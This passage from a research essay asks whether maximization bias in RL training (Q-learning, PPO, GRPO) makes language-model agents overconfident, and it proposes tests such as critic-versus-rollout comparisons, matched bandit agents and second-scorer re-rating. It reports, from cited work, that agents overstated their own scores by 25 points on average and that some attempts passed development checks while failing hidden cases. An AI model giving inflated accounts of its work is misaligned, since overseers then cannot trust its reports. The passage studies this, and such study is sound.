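$$\kappa_k\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\kappa_k$ is again the expected highest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the inflation when each option succeeds half the time, so that σ = 0.5.

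| Options | 16 trials of each | 64 trials of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Inflation therefore grows with the number of options and with the noise, and halves when the data per option quadruples. An independent estimate of the winning option's value would remove the inflation in every row. There is no reason to expect this pattern if the agent has merely learned to state high numbers from text or from a reward model.

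To test whether the bias carries over, an experimenter must vary the number of options *during training*. Varying the number shown to an already trained agent tests only the selection it makes at that moment. Other causes of overconfidence would respond to different changes.

| Possible cause | Change that should reduce overconfidence |
|---|---|
| Maximization bias in training | Fewer options, less noise or more data per option in training |
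| Imitation of overconfident people | Training text with accurate forecasts |
| Preference training | A reward model that does not favour confident wording |
| GRPO's division by the standard deviation | Leaving out the division |
| Poor knowledge of one's limits | Feedback on results from similar tasks |
| Benchmarks chosen for difficulty | Tasks chosen without regard to agents' results |

If inflated estimates also propagate, the overestimate should be largest early in an attempt, because it has passed back through more steps. Studies that collected several estimates during each attempt do not consistently show this. All the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more overconfident as they worked. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate fell from 87% a quarter of the way through to 67% at three quarters, but its estimates for finished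 repairs averaged 77%.

### Comparing a critic with fresh attempts

The most direct test is to check whether a critic's estimates are too high on average. An experimenter would save 1,000 states during PPO training, record the critic's estimate for each, and run 64 new attempts from each state with the policy whose returns the critic predicts.

If the reward is 0 or 1, the result of one attempt has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average of 64 attempts has a standard error of at most 0.5/√64 = 0.0625. Averaging over 1,000 states reduces this to at most 0.0625/√1000, or about 0.002.

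The critic's error also varies between states. If its standard deviation is 0.1, the choice of states contributes a standard error of about 0.003, and the total standard error is about 0.004. An average overestimate of 0.02 would then be easy to detect. The states should come from many tasks, because errors within one task tend to be similar.

A positive average would not establish maximization bias, since a critic could overrate every state for some other reason. The experimenter should therefore freeze a copy of the critic, train the policy against it, and save another 1,000 states that the new policy reaches. The new attempts from these states should still use the *original* policy, to keep the true values comparable. If training has drawn the policy towards overrated states, the average error will be higher in the second sample, as it was in the example of two states with opposite errors.

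The comparison should be repeated with λ = 1, where the critic's errors can't favour one action over another on average. If the error rose clearly more under heavy bootstrapping than with λ = 1, that would be evidence that maximization bias reaches PPO. An equal rise in both cases, or no rise in either, would be evidence against it for the system tested. Neither result would show whether the finished agent overestimates its prospects.

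Each sample requires 64,000 attempts, which is practical for short mathematics problems but takes a lot of compute for agents that take dozens of turns. A first version could use existing data, such as the continuations sampled for the main accuracy test in *TPPO*, to calculate whether the critic's estimates were too high or too low on average.

### Training matched agents

Another test would be to train copies of one language model with Q-learning, PPO and GRPO on the same task. The agent first chooses between a noisy room and a quiet room, then presses one of the eight buttons there. Each button in the noisy room gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, while each button in the quiet room always gives 0.5. Every button therefore has an expected reward of 0.5, so an unbiased method should not systematically favor either room.

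Q-learning values a room by its highest button estimate. After 16 trials of each button, it would value the noisy room at about 0.68 and the quiet one at 0.5. GRPO uses observed returns, which average 0.5 in both rooms. Its division by the standard deviation favours neither room here, because the noisy payoffs are symmetric around 0.5. PPO with λ = 1 should also favour neither room on average, but PPO with a lower λ might favour one if its critic's errors last long enough.

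Early luck will make individual runs settle on one room, so the experimenter has to compare averages over many runs. With 400 runs per method, the standard error of the share of runs in which the agent prefers the noisy room is at most 2.5 percentage points. The experimenter should measure this share throughout training, because a Q-learning agent that keeps pressing an overrated button will eventually correct its estimate.

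If agents trained with PPO preferred the noisy room, and the preference grew with the number of buttons and shrank with more trials of each, that would be evidence that the bias carries over. If Q-learning produced this preference but PPO and GRPO did not, that would be evidence against it. If even Q-learning produced no preference, the experiment would be too insensitive to tell. Double Q-learning could serve as a further check, because it uses separate estimates to choose and evaluate actions, which should remove most of the preference.

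The bandit tasks of Schmied and colleagues would be a good starting point, because they already come with 5, 10 or 20 buttons and three levels of noise. The experimenter would need to add Q-learning and give the buttons within each task different amounts of noise.

The experimenter should then give the trained agents new problems, including disputes in which they can fight or settle, and record their choices and their stated chances of success. If only the Q-learning agents overrated fighting, the bias would have spread from training to new judgements, but only under Q-learning. If all the agents overstated their chances equally, the likely cause would be something they share, such as the original model.

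### Rating the winner again

The remaining test uses a second scorer to check the first one's choice. An agent produces 16 plans, one scorer picks the best, and another scorer rates the winner. If the second score is lower, the first scorer may have overrated the plan by chance, or the second may be stricter. To tell these apart, both scorers also rate a plan picked at random. Subtracting the random plan's drop from the winner's drop gives the part caused by selection, which should grow with the number of plans.

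OWE-Bench is close to a working example. Cole and colleagues scored each of eight attempts on the cases available during development and again on hidden cases. Choosing the attempt with the best development score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random attempt, about half the gain from always choosing the truly best one. Selection helped even though the development scores were too high.

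Development scores were on average 18 points higher than hidden scores across all the attempts, so choosing among the eight did not cause that gap. But agents had used the development cases to choose between versions of their work within each attempt, which could have contributed. The gap averaged about 11 points where the hidden cases resembled the development cases, and about 21 to 24 points in the other groups of tasks. Much of the gap therefore probably came from conditions the agents had not tested.

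Errors that both scorers share escape this check. Take the earlier case of 16 candidates in which quality and scoring errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The winner scores 2.50 on average but is worth 1.25. If the second scorer's errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ with the first scorer's, its average score for the winner is

$$1.25 + 1.25\rho$$

The second score is 1.25 if the errors are independent, which reveals all of the inflation, but 2.25 if their correlation is 0.8, which reveals only a fifth of it.

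Agents that check their own work can have this problem. Cole and colleagues found that agents estimated their own score in 89% of runs, and these estimates exceeded the hidden score by 25 points on average. In software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every development check but scored zero on the hidden cases. A second scorer that relied on the same development cases would have approved those attempts too.

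A larger drop for winners than for random plans would show that the chosen plans' scores were inflated, but not that the bias carried over from training. To test for that, the agents trained by Q-learning, PPO and GRPO should each rate and choose among the same sets of plans. If the extra drop is equally large for all of them, selection at the time of use is enough to explain it. If it is larger after Q-learning or PPO, and grows with the number of options compared during training, that would be evidence that the bias carried over. If there is no extra drop, either the scores were accurate or the two scorers made the same mistakes, and the plans would have to be carried out to find out which.
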